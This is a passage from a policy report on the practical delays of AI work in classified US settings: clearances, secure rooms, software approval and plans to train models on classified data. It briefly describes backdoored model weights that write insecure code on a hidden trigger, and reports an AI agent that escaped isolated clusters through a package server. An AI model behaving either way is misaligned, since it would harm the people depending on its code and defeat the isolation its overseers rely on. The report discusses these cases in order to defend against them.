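Sharing SCIFs is the obvious remedy, since a small firm may need one for only a few days a month. Some landlords already rent out accredited space, but Area Development describes the providers as few and expensive, and some agencies don't let contractors use them. The federation proposes a pilot program in which private operators would run such rooms for many cleared companies at once. The federation says Congress endorsed the idea in two earlier laws, with little measurable result.

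*H.R. 6326*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in November 2025, would require the Pentagon to write a plan for speeding up accreditation. The plan would have to consider standard designs that need less review, and a policy of allowing security paperwork, construction and computer installation to happen at the same time. Overlapping these steps could save months without relaxing any standard. The bill also addresses mobile connections to the Secret and Top Secret networks inside contractors' SCIFs, because a room with no authorized network is useful mainly for talking and reading.

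A temporary secure working area is a quicker option for occasional use. It needs no special construction, and an accrediting official can approve it for up to 12 months. The company may use it for highly classified work for less than 40 hours a month and may not store any SCI there. These limits allow briefings but rule out running experiments every day.

Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* that users of the mobile SCIFs will still need a facility clearance, which is the government's approval of the company itself. A company can't apply for one on its own. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and officials then examine its structure, its senior managers and any foreign ownership or influence. A firm that works only in other people's secure rooms can hold a version of the clearance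 that doesn't allow it to keep classified material on its own premises, and such firms stand to gain most from the network. A large AI lab would easily find a sponsor, but it might have to answer detailed questions about its foreign investors.

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has begun to tackle the sponsorship problem. Under its Bridge Program, it plans to put suitable start-ups through the clearance process before they have won a major contract, and to hold the clearance on their behalf for more than a year (DefenseScoop's *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (2026)). Blake Moore, the chief operating officer of the agency that grants these clearances, said that it was already processing such companies five to six times faster, but he did not give the old or new processing times. The speedup sounds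 plausible because the agency now checks the company, its people and its building in parallel.

### How long a clearance takes

Each employee also needs a personal clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of these clearances in three phases. The applicant and employer submit the forms, investigators check the applicant's history, and an adjudicator decides whether the person is eligible.

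In September 2026, ClearanceJobs reported DCSA's latest averages for contractor employees. A new Top Secret clearance took 243 days, with 20 for the forms, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance took 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. Other official figures from the same year are much lower.

| Top Secret | Secret | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
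| 57 days | 44 days | January–March 2026 | Investigation only, fastest 90 percent of cases |
| 60 days | 40 days | April–June 2026 | Investigation only, fastest 90 percent |
| 205 days | 92 days | October–December 2025 | Whole process, fastest 90 percent, all of government |
| 227 days | 156 days | October–December 2025 | Whole process, fastest 90 percent, contractors |
| 243 days | 197 days | Reported September 2026 | Whole process, all cases, contractors |

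The investigation figures come from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of officials in charge of reforming the system. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) called the 57 days the fastest in more than a decade, though that figure covers only one phase. The 205-day figure comes from *DCSA Processing Times*, a job-board article that compares the competing measures, and the 227-day figure from ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026). Because the last row also includes the slow cases, the table can't show whether contractors' waits grew during 2026.

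A minority of Top Secret applicants appear to wait more than a year before adjudication starts. If the 60-day average for the fastest 90% of investigations and the 97-day average for all investigations covered the same group of people, the slowest tenth would average 430 days. This is a rough estimate because the groups differ slightly, with one including government employees.

For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than investigation, though the council still describes investigation as the longest phase. Cutting the 97-day investigation in half would still leave a total of about 195 days, compared with the council's target of 75 for the whole process.

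Some older figures were wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 42 official statistics on timeliness and found 36 inaccurate, with a third of the 42 off by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors came from how DCSA calculated averages for the fastest 90 percent of cases. It should have removed the slowest tenth once and averaged each phase over the remaining cases, but it removed the slowest tenth separately for each phase. A person with a quick investigation and a very slow adjudication was therefore counted in the investigation average but not in the adjudication average, which made every phase look shorter. For one agency, the correct average for the opening phase was 36 days, not 28.

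This error affected published figures from 2020 to 2024, and DCSA says it corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward. GAO also found that official processing times left out up to 15 days that applicants spent filling in and correcting their forms. Officials planned to start counting that time in fiscal year 2026. The 243-day figure is probably the best available, but it rests on DCSA's own records, and GAO's audit came too early to test it.

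The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of government workers can start after a preliminary check, before their clearance is final. *DCSA Processing Times* gives an average of 23 days for this check in high-risk jobs. These numbers come from an incomplete survey of agencies and include many jobs that involve no secrets. Workers who start early do not yet have permission to read SCI, so an AI lab could use the early start mainly for unclassified work.

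Clearances can cause delays even after they are granted. The government now checks cleared people continuously instead of every few years, and someone has to resolve each alert about a debt or an arrest. Contractors complained to DCSA that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new program, and that there is no deadline for resolving it. The backlog of such cases grew from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026.

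### Researchers who cannot apply

The waiting times apply only to eligible people. Under the industrial security rules, a company's employees must be US citizens to get an ordinary clearance. The government can give a foreign citizen with rare skills a limited access authorization, but this goes only up to Secret and doesn't cover intelligence or Restricted Data. Close allies get some special treatment, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center has issued guidance on placing their officers in American SCIFs. Those officers come under agreements between governments, so Canadian citizenship alone would not qualify a researcher at a private lab.

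AI labs don't appear to publish the citizenship of their staff. The closest good data come from the think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which covers authors at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some foreigners are among the 37 percent, but some of the more than 60 percent who first studied abroad have since become citizens, so the share without citizenship could be well below 60 percent. It is still likely to be large, and most permanent residents must wait at least five years for citizenship.

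A lab could keep its foreign researchers on the low side (the unclassified network) as long as its methods stayed unclassified. If the government classified the training code, much of the research staff would lose access to their own work. A lab that guards only its own secrets has more freedom to decide who gets access, and the SL5 design relies on private vetting.

People who get clearances lose most remote work. They can read papers or write unclassified code at home, but must go to an accredited room for anything that involves SCI. If a training run fails at two in the morning, an engineer at a private lab can restart it from a laptop at home, while a classified lab has to leave the chips idle until someone drives in, or pay for a night shift. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks. A classified lab also can't hire a specialist in another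 city unless that city has a room connected to the same network. Mobile SCIFs might help with this, if the Pentagon allowed a private lab to occupy one for long.

### A 500-person team

Suppose an AI lab with 500 employees decides to move all its work to the Top Secret level. It already has a facility clearance and rents a finished SCIF, and everyone who is eligible applies on the first day. The other assumptions are as follows:

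- 200 of the 500 are not US citizens and can't apply.
- 20 already have the right clearance and start at once, since the Pentagon needs only a day or two to transfer one between its own programs.
- Of the other 280, 10 percent withdraw or fail, which leaves 252.
- Waits average 243 days and follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for delays in which most cases bunch together and a few drag on. The spread is a guess, set so that half the applicants finish within 203 days.

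On these assumptions, 9 percent of the 252 have their clearance after three months, 43 percent after six and 69 percent after nine. The first row below also includes the 20 who already had one. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Case | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 43 | 128 | 194 | 272 |
| Only 100 non-citizens | 51 | 166 | 256 | 362 |
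| Average wait of 75 days, the official target | 205 | 262 | 270 | 272 |

After nine months, fewer than 40% of the original team could work in the SCIF. Faster clearance processing would help greatly in the first six months, but it wouldn't help the 228 people who never gain access. In the long run, the citizenship rule limits this lab more than processing delays do.

Head counts also overstate how much work the lab could do in the early months, because a training project may depend on a handful of specialists and the lab can't choose whose clearance arrives first. If a project needs five particular people, all of whom will eventually pass, the chance that all five have their clearances is between 1 and 2 percent after six months and about 16 percent after nine. The lab could reduce this problem by training substitutes or by applying for its key people's clearances well before the move.

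If the lab had to build its own SCIF, the room would replace clearances as the main delay. Planning, construction and accreditation would take 18 months, and by then about 260 of the 272 people would have clearances. A rented or mobile room would let work start up to a year earlier, but more people would then still be waiting for clearances.

If a lab keeps hiring ten citizens a month and they wait an average of eight months for their clearances, it will always have about 80 people on the payroll who can't yet do the classified part of their jobs. They can work on unclassified systems in the meantime if the lab has kept enough useful work there.

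## Getting open-source software approved for defence networks

Engineers cleared to work in a SCIF still can't install whatever software they like. Nearly all AI code depends on open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on. An AI project may use only a few dozen libraries directly, but those depend on others, and the total can run to hundreds. Many of the authors are volunteers unknown to the Pentagon. An attacker who takes over one of these libraries can run code on every machine that installs it.

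Pentagon officials see open source as both essential and dangerous. In *Software Development and Open Source Software*, a 2022 memo to military leaders, the Department of Defense's chief information officer called it "the bedrock of the software-defined world" but warned that adversaries could use it to slip malicious code into military systems. *Accelerating Secure Software*, a department memo from April 2025, described the widespread use of open source as a "significant and ongoing challenge."

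### What the policy permits

There is no general ban on open-source software. Under the 2022 memo, programs should first adopt existing government or open-source software, then consider buying a commercial product, and write their own only if neither is suitable. Officials who reject software merely because it is open source may be going against legal preferences for commercial products, which include open-source software. The Department of Defense also asked network operators not to "unduly" restrict developers' access to public code repositories, but this is only a recommendation, so cautious operators can still block access.

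The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, sets the current rules. It keeps the preference for free open-source software over paid versions. Before using any outside component, a program must consider whether someone will maintain it, whether the source is trustworthy, what other components it needs, how its developers handle security flaws, whether they sign their releases, and whether a foreign adversary could influence the project.

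Any "non-trivial" open-source component needs a further review of its license, its leadership and the way its community checks proposed changes. Reviewers must distinguish projects run by established foundations, such as Apache, from those run by individuals or small groups that nobody audits. Every component, including those that other components bring in, goes on a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a program contains.

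DoW doesn't define "non-trivial," and the amount of work depends heavily on how a security office interprets it. Consider a hypothetical project that uses 300 libraries, of which the team chose 30 and the rest came along as dependencies. If each review takes four hours, an office that requires reviews of all 300 would create 30 weeks of work for one person. Another office could read the same rule as covering only the 30 the team chose, which would take three weeks.

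Research teams may avoid much of this at first, because the instruction excludes software developed with research and prototyping money until it goes into acquisition or operational use. An AI team with such funding could try out libraries under lighter rules, although its network would still need an authorization to operate, and the team would face the postponed reviews when it wanted to put the model into service. Intelligence systems also remain subject to the Director of National Intelligence's rules.

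DoW treats AI-written code as "unverified input," and a person must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Developers may not paste non-public code into an AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems. A team that relies on coding agents therefore has to get the agents approved too.

### One library's route to a Secret network

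*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) describes how one unit, the 42nd Communications Squadron, handles requests from Air Force base programmers for software such as a library for cleaning up text data. The paper draws on 17 interviews with Air Force and Navy staff.

The programmer first checks the base's list of approved products, then the Air Force's. If the software is on neither, a local board decides whether the mission justifies it. An approved request goes to a headquarters in Illinois, and specialists at the Air Force Network Integration Center check the code for vulnerabilities. A security manager passes their recommendation to the squadron's commander. The authorizing official, the senior person who accepts the risk, then makes the final decision, which is valid for three years.

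The squadron uses the same procedure for hardware and entire networks, so it is burdensome for a small library. A team that already has an authorized system can instead add the library as a change to that system. But Carroll (2026) points out in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that significant changes may have to go back to the authorizing official, and the rules don't define "significant" precisely. A program can install an update and risk a dispute later, or wait months for an answer before installing it.

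The library must also cross to the high side. For this transfer, according to Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, staff or automatic systems scan the file for malware and check its type and origin, and some sites require two people to take part. Sonatype argues that these checks don't establish what the software contains, though it sells tools for inspecting software in isolated networks and so has an interest in finding fault with them. A correctly labelled file can still include an old component with a known flaw.

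Even a scan of a program's contents can miss flaws. Sonatype examined an open-source flight control program and found no violations in the components that ship with it. But a third of those components had no usable version number, and the scanner could not have flagged them because it works by comparing version numbers with lists of flawed versions.

After the transfer, administrators put the library in an internal repository and the programmer installs it. Much of this process repeats for each new version, so a frequently updated library causes recurring delays even if its first approval was quick.

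### A replacement for burned discs

In June 2025 DISA announced a new way to move software between its unclassified and classified networks. Previously, people often had to burn files onto CDs and carry them across, according to *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025). DISA has now connected its Level 5 and Level 6 software factories, which are shared sets of tools for building and testing programs, through an approved cross-domain solution from AWS.

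This should remove the need to carry files over on disc, though they still have to pass the security checks. Mohseni, who works for DISA, calls the process faster but gives no transfer times before or after the change. The closest public figure is the 10 to 15 minutes for a file on Livermore's fast link. The service is for users of DISA's development tools and reaches only the Secret level, so it would not by itself help a lab working on Top Secret systems.

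### How long authorization takes

No good measurement of authorization times exists. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on the whole process or its individual stages and found none. Officials do give estimates. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said authorization can take as long as two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Stanley thinks an AI model delayed that long would be out of date before it reached its users.

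| Estimate | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 18 months, sometimes 24 | Published literature and interviews | Porchia and Finkenstadt |
| Up to 24 months | Statement by a Pentagon official | GovCIO Media |
| Up to 36 months | A security firm's internal survey of 20 projects | Carroll |
| As little as 5 weeks | The Air Force's streamlined Fast Track process | Porchia and Finkenstadt |

These estimates may all be right, because people count from different dates. A program manager counts from the day the contract is awarded, a contractor from the day the requirements become clear, and an authorizing official from the day a complete file arrives. An official can therefore truthfully report a two-month review to a company that has been waiting for a year and a half.

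Much of the wait seems to come before anyone examines the software. The Air Force has had more than two dozen authorizing officials for different kinds of systems, and no common directory lists them. Carroll reports that one program at the Defense Innovation Unit found an official with a backlog of more than a year. Programs then have to learn what that official wants. The government's catalog contains more than 1,000 security controls, and several hundred apply to a typical military system, but officials often care most about a smaller set that they haven't published. In the security firm's survey, more than half of the projects lost time waiting for logins to the websites with the requirements.

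The paperwork can also be slow. Porchia and Finkenstadt count 17 tasks that a program must complete in sequence in the Pentagon's compliance database. Completing them takes from weeks to more than six months. Interviewees repeatedly said there was too little formal training in the process, and most staff discovered their mistakes only at the final approval.

For an AI lab, authorization is mainly a start-up delay, and it can overlap with others. A contractor's new Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average, so a six-month authorization that began on the same day would hold up few people. An 18-month authorization would leave cleared engineers without an approved system for most of a year. The lab might also need several authorizations. Carroll notes that an unclassified development copy needs its own, and that a military system with SCI on it needs a second approval from the intelligence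 side.

One official can in theory accept another's work instead of repeating it, but officials can't search each other's files, and they ask for different forms and tests. They also have little to gain from trusting a colleague's judgment, since they may be blamed for a breach but not for a delay. Congress has started to change that with section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires deadlines, written reasons for delays, a way to appeal and regular reports to Congress. If those reports become public, they could provide the first reliable figures.

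### Platform One and Iron Bank

The Air Force has tried to reduce the work each authorization takes. Its Platform One offers programs a computing environment whose security has already been assessed. A team that builds its application there inherits protections such as login checks, activity logs and network barriers, and doesn't have to document them again.

Carroll says that platforms of this kind can supply more than 80 percent of the required controls for applications designed to run on them. Staff at TRANSCOM, the military's transportation command, gave Porchia and Finkenstadt's interviewers a similar figure of about 80 percent for their own platform. At that rate, a team whose system needed 400 controls would have about 80 left. The authorizing official would still have to sign, and the hours of work might not fall by 80 percent, because the remaining controls concern the application's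 own code, which may well be the hardest part to assess.

Iron Bank, part of Platform One, applies the same idea to open-source software. It stores containers, which are bundles of software. After one team does the security work on a container, other programs can download it along with the security evidence.

Iron Bank's *Getting Started* describes how a container gets approved. A contributor runs an automatic scan on the container, fixes what can be fixed and scans it again. The contributor then writes justifications for the remaining flaws, for example that the program never uses the faulty function. The container moves to a development branch for another scan, and Iron Bank's hardening team does the final review. Iron Bank says that parts of this process are manual and involve "substantial human effort."

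Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets deadlines according to how serious a flaw is:

| Severity | Time to justify | Time to fix or reduce the risk | Findings tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days | 1 |
| High | 10 days | 35 days | 4 |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days | No number given |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days | No number given |

A limit of one critical finding is strict for an AI container, which may hold hundreds of packages. The deadlines are targets, so a prospective user can't work out from them how long contributors actually take.

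A policy change in 2022 did more to speed up updates. Iron Bank began releasing them immediately, before contributors had justified all the findings, and labelling some containers as verified or unverified depending on how closely they had been reviewed. Users no longer have to wait for the paperwork to get a fix. But their own security office must decide whether to accept an incompletely reviewed update, and a cautious office may still make them wait. Iron Bank therefore shortens the delay most for programs whose officials trust its work.

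### Authorizing the process instead of each release

Continuous authorization covers updates to a program's own software. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, got approval for its development process as a whole. Its programmers could then release new versions without separate authorization, as long as each one went through the approved tests.

Porchia and Finkenstadt describe a similar effort at TRANSCOM. Automatic tools inspect the code as soon as a programmer uploads it, and officials can watch the system's known flaws on a dashboard. A release that passes all the checks can go into use. A new library goes through the same checks, so the programmer may learn within minutes that it has a known vulnerability.

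A team that releases often could gain a great deal from not having to wait for reviews. If programmers spent 14 days on each version and then waited 30 days for a review before starting the next, they would finish about eight versions a year. Without the wait, they would finish 26. The true gain would usually be smaller, because teams can work on the next version during the review.

The first authorization is as hard to get as before. The Pentagon's 2024 criteria require continuous monitoring, active defenses against attack and an automated development process, all of which a new company has to build first. Carroll found that the most impressive claims, such as an "ATO in a day," come from programs that had already built these. In the formula for a project's length, continuous authorization lowers *r*, the waiting in each cycle, but may raise *S*, the start-up delay.

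The Pentagon's Software Fast Track, which is separate from the Air Force's similarly named process, is meant to help with the first approval. An April 2025 memo launched it with a 90-day deadline for a plan. The DoD CIO's July 2025 slides, *Software Fast Track Initiative*, outlined three steps: an outside assessor examines the product, the department approves it, and automatic tools monitor it afterward. Companies submitted more than 500 responses, and officials hoped to draft the framework by the end of July, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans to Release Final SWFT Framework in July*. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* reported that by December the department was turning the 90-day effort into a permanent program.

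No public figures appear to show that Fast Track has shortened approvals. Outside assessors could relieve the shortage of government staff who understand modern software, but only officials can legally accept the risk on the government's behalf. If the longest wait is for an official's signature, faster assessments may do little to shorten the overall approval time.

The Pentagon is also testing AI agents. Stanley told an AWS conference that AI could write much of the compliance paperwork people now type out. This would save a company work, and some of the 17 database tasks might take days instead of months, but it would help less when a program is still trying to find out which official to ask.

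### What a slow intake prevents

Some delay is useful, as an attack on the compression library XZ Utils showed in 2024. Someone using the name Jia Tan had helped with the project for about two years and become one of its maintainers. On February 24 the project published a release with a hidden back door that could let an attacker run commands on a computer through its remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the cause and warned the public on March 29, almost five weeks after the release.

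The bad release had been available for nearly five weeks. It reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux, but not Debian's stable version, which adopts new releases slowly. A classified network that adopted releases as slowly would have avoided it too. Livermore's daily package mirror, by contrast, is built to deliver new software by the next weekday morning.

Checking the release would probably have helped less than waiting. Scanners mainly look for known flaws, and nobody had reported this one. A reviewer following the 2026 instruction might have worried that a couple of individuals ran the project, but the same is true of many libraries that the military can't easily do without. Jia Tan's record as a contributor looked good. A 30-day wait would have been too short, though, because it would have let the release in four days before Freund's warning.

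An air gap would have given some protection even after installation, because the attacker needed to connect to the infected machine. Isolation can also block an intruder's way out. Sonatype describes a recent intrusion in which an AI agent gained control of several computer clusters in under 13 hours and escaped through a package server connected to the internet. A package mirror built to serve an isolated network can therefore undo part of that isolation if it has a live connection in both directions.

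The same wait also delays repairs. A fix arrives on average three and a half days after its release if the network accepts software weekly, and about 45 days after if it accepts software quarterly. Meanwhile the flaw is public, and anyone who gets onto the network, including an insider, can look up how to exploit it. Sonatype points out that an unchanged component can become the most dangerous thing on an isolated network when someone outside discovers a flaw in it. The network's defenders also need regular deliveries of vulnerability data to learn about such flaws.

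Some testimony indicates that slow approvals keep old software in use on classified networks, though there is no good count of how much. An AWS employee told Carroll that slow authorizations can stop the company from bringing more secure designs to its Secret and Top Secret clouds. A former intelligence officer described critical fixes "sitting on the shelf" while they waited for approval, and believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths. That is one person's belief about an unnamed case, but slow approvals can delay fixes whether or not it is correct.

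A sensible compromise is to hold ordinary new versions for a month or two and let urgent security fixes through quickly. An attacker can still disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix, so people would have to examine these fixes closely, but they would have far fewer files to check. Among AI researchers, the delay would mostly affect those who want a library's newest features, and many experiments can run well on a version from two months ago.

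### AI models as software

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, enters a classified network much as a software library does, as a file from a public website with a license and some supporting code. Livermore's classified chatbot service runs two such models, from Meta and OpenAI. Sonatype says that security offices mostly judge models by their country of origin and whether the files contain malware, and that almost none keep a full record of the training data, license and exact version of the models they admit. Section 6603 of the 2026 defense authorization act addresses the use of public models in classified settings.

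The usual checks work poorly on model weights. A scanner can catch model files that run code when opened, but it can't detect behavior that someone has trained into the model, such as writing insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain agency. Reviewers can't read weights the way an expert can read a library's source code, so they have to test the model's behavior, and their tests may miss whatever triggers the problem. Even on an isolated network, the model could give bad advice or damage the code it works on.

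The 2026 instruction already directs programs to consider foreign influence when they choose outside software, so officials can reject Chinese AI models case by case. Some members of Congress have proposed barring Chinese AI from federal agencies altogether.

A ban based on a model's origin would be quick to apply when the origin is clear, and it would spare reviewers a judgment they have no reliable way to make. But origin is only a rough guide to safety. An American company may build its product on a Chinese model, and an attacker anywhere can plant text on public websites in the hope that an American developer will train on it. A ban wouldn't affect the two models at Livermore. If it also covered contractors, they might have more trouble on the low side, where they would need to find out which models their programmers' coding tools use.

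## The Pentagon's plan to train AI models on classified data

Most of the AI models the Pentagon wants on its classified networks come directly from American companies rather than from public download sites. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms to run their AI on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. These agreements cover finished models, but officials have also discussed letting companies train their models on classified data, which would bring a small part of AI development inside the air gap.

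### From agreement to use

The Department of War's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives no deployment dates. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, it was unclear whether all eight companies already had authorization for the classified networks, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer questions about it. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the contract terms were still secret. Warren (2026) also asked why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

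Some of the deals predated the announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) dates the company's classified agreement to February 27. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* mentions a similar deal for Grok, for which Warren's letter cites a February 23 news report.

The clearest sign of actual use came in September from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He said that people who work with Maven, Palantir's military intelligence software, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok "way faster" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had previously used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks.

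The table compares these dates with the arrival of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan in February, and DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reported that ChatGPT had become available.

| Model and system | Agreement | Confirmed in use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
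| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Announced February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 203 days |
| ChatGPT in Maven (classified) | February 27, 2026 | By September 10, 2026 | 195 days or less |
| Grok in Maven (classified) | Reported February 23, 2026 | By September 10, 2026 | About 200 days or less |
| The other six companies | May 1, 2026 | No public date | Unknown |

The Maven figures are probably too high. Michael said Maven had finished moving off Claude "months ago." If that means at least two months, the replacements were working by about July 10, within four and a half months of OpenAI's agreement. The unknown lag matters less for Microsoft and AWS, because both already ran AI services in their classified clouds.

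The classified deployment may well have been faster than the unclassified one. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported a launch date in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, but the launch slipped by almost two months. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions months of security testing before the launch. The Pentagon urgently needed a replacement for Claude in Maven, while GenAI.mil already had Google's Gemini, and this difference in urgency seems to have affected the speed of deployment more than the difference in secrecy did.

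Both deployments look slow beside the official target. In a January 2026 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered officials to arrange for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. When ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil, users got GPT-5.4 Terra, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that the newer GPT-5.6 Terra would come "soon." Officials also want to extend GenAI.mil to the classified networks. In May, one official expected more models within a few months, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), but the August additions were for unclassified work.

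People on a government network can have an AI model and still be less productive than people outside it. One anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns an unclassified system. The official blamed missing connections: GenAI.mil could not read the official's inbox, let other programs call the model, or let the official build agents. In May, the Pentagon said the same platform had hundreds of thousands of agents, so the Pentagon and the official may mean different things by the word. A classified network would need the same connections, and each would need approval.

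### A copy of the model in a government data center

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarizes the report, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data center on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would continue to own the data. Company employees would see it only in rare cases, and only if they had clearances.

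Until then, models on classified networks could read secret documents and answer questions about them, but nothing they read changed their weights.

Before using classified data, the Pentagon planned to test how well the models performed on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. Livermore's programmers similarly debug on an unclassified twin of El Capitan before moving to El Capitan itself. Company engineers without clearances can help with this testing because none of the data is secret. The method works only as far as the unclassified images resemble the classified ones, because any fault that depends on the difference will turn up later on the classified system.

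Once the classified data arrive, the limit on company staff could cause recurring delays, like the review of error logs at Livermore. Engineers who train models often find faults by reading the examples the model gets wrong, and a cleared official would have to describe those examples to them in terms that are safe to share.

Since March, neither the Pentagon nor any of the companies appears to have announced that this training has begun, or that officials have accredited a data center for it. The training may have started in secret. The military versions of ChatGPT and Grok that opened in August run on an unclassified platform, so they are not evidence that it has.

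Some changes that adapt a model for military use require no classified data. Documents that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit include a request for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Either way, a company could make such a change on its own chips, with its whole staff, and deliver the finished model. Training inside the air gap is worth the trouble only when what the model has to learn is secret.

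### Adapting a model and training one from scratch

Under the plan, training starts from a copy of a working model and continues on new material, which adjusts the existing weights. A lab that trains from scratch starts with random weights and has to teach the model everything, including grammar.

The difference is easiest to see in computing power. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses at each step and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The example here uses a model with 200 billion such weights and two million classified documents of 5,000 tokens each, about as many documents as the Terrier chatbot at Los Alamos covers. That makes 10 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 20 trillion for training from scratch. The times below assume 1,000 chips that each do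 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| | Adapting a finished model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 billion tokens | 20 trillion tokens |
| Operations | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Time on 1,000 chips | About 8 hours | About 23 months |
| Earlier experiments | Perhaps 30 | Perhaps 3,000 |
| Staff | A small team | Hundreds |

The last two rows are guesses, and real projects vary a lot. Even if the guesses are off by a factor of five, the two jobs still differ greatly in size. A thousand chips would be a modest share of what Microsoft says its classified clouds can link together, so the Pentagon could probably adapt a model today without building anything new.

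Engineers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. In a common version, they pair each large table of weights with two thin ones. An 8,192 × 8,192 table holds about 67 million numbers, while two 8,192 × 16 tables together hold about 262,000, or 0.4 percent as many. Training an adapter mainly saves memory, so the job fits on fewer chips.

For adaptation, the secret documents are already on the high side, so the model is the only large thing to bring in, and it only has to be brought in once. Training from scratch uses text that comes nearly all from outside. Twenty trillion tokens take up roughly 80 terabytes, which couriers could carry on a few disks, but researchers keep changing which text they include and how they filter it. Each change could mean another delivery and another round of screening.

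The small experiments used to choose a model's structure, data and settings matter most for engineering velocity. Suppose a team runs ten experiments at a time and isolation adds a one-day wait to every round. An adaptation that needs thirty experiments takes three rounds, so it finishes three days late. Three thousand experiments take 300 rounds, so the waits add about ten months.

A successful classified adaptation would therefore be little evidence that a classified lab could build the next frontier model. It would show that staff can bring in a model, run a training job on classified data and test the result, all of which such a lab would need to do. But the team would be relying on the results of thousands of experiments that the company had already run on internet-connected systems, with all of its researchers and whatever software they liked. Failure would be more informative, because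 if the Pentagon couldn't manage thirty experiments behind an air gap, it would be hard to believe that a classified lab could manage three thousand.

Reinforcement learning lies somewhere in between. A model attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This can use far more computing than training on a set of documents, and engineers have to invent the tasks, find out how the model can score well without doing them properly, and try again. A classified project that used large-scale reinforcement learning would be a much better test of engineering speed than the one MIT Technology Review described, though it would still start from a model that someone else had built.

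### Open models that agencies train themselves

Palantir and NVIDIA offer a way to adapt models without a company's closed weights. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that agencies can train NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models on their own data, using isolated computers, and keep the resulting weights. Palantir's software handles deployment, controls which data each part of the system may use and records what happens.

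This arrangement reduces traffic across the air gap, because an agency can collect feedback from its own users and retrain the model without sending anything to the low side. The agency also has less need to wait for a developer's cleared employees. But it gives up the strongest closed models, and it has to find its own people who can train a model or pay Palantir for them.

Independent researchers can check the public version of an open model for flaws and bias, which is why NVIDIA argues that open models are safer. But they can't examine the changes an agency makes by training its copy on classified data, so they can't find any new faults the training introduces.

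The article relies on the companies' statements. It names no agency that has trained a model this way and gives no figures for how long a training cycle takes. Its examples, such as food safety and interstate highways, come mostly from civilian government, so the first customers may not work with classified data.

### Weights that contain secrets

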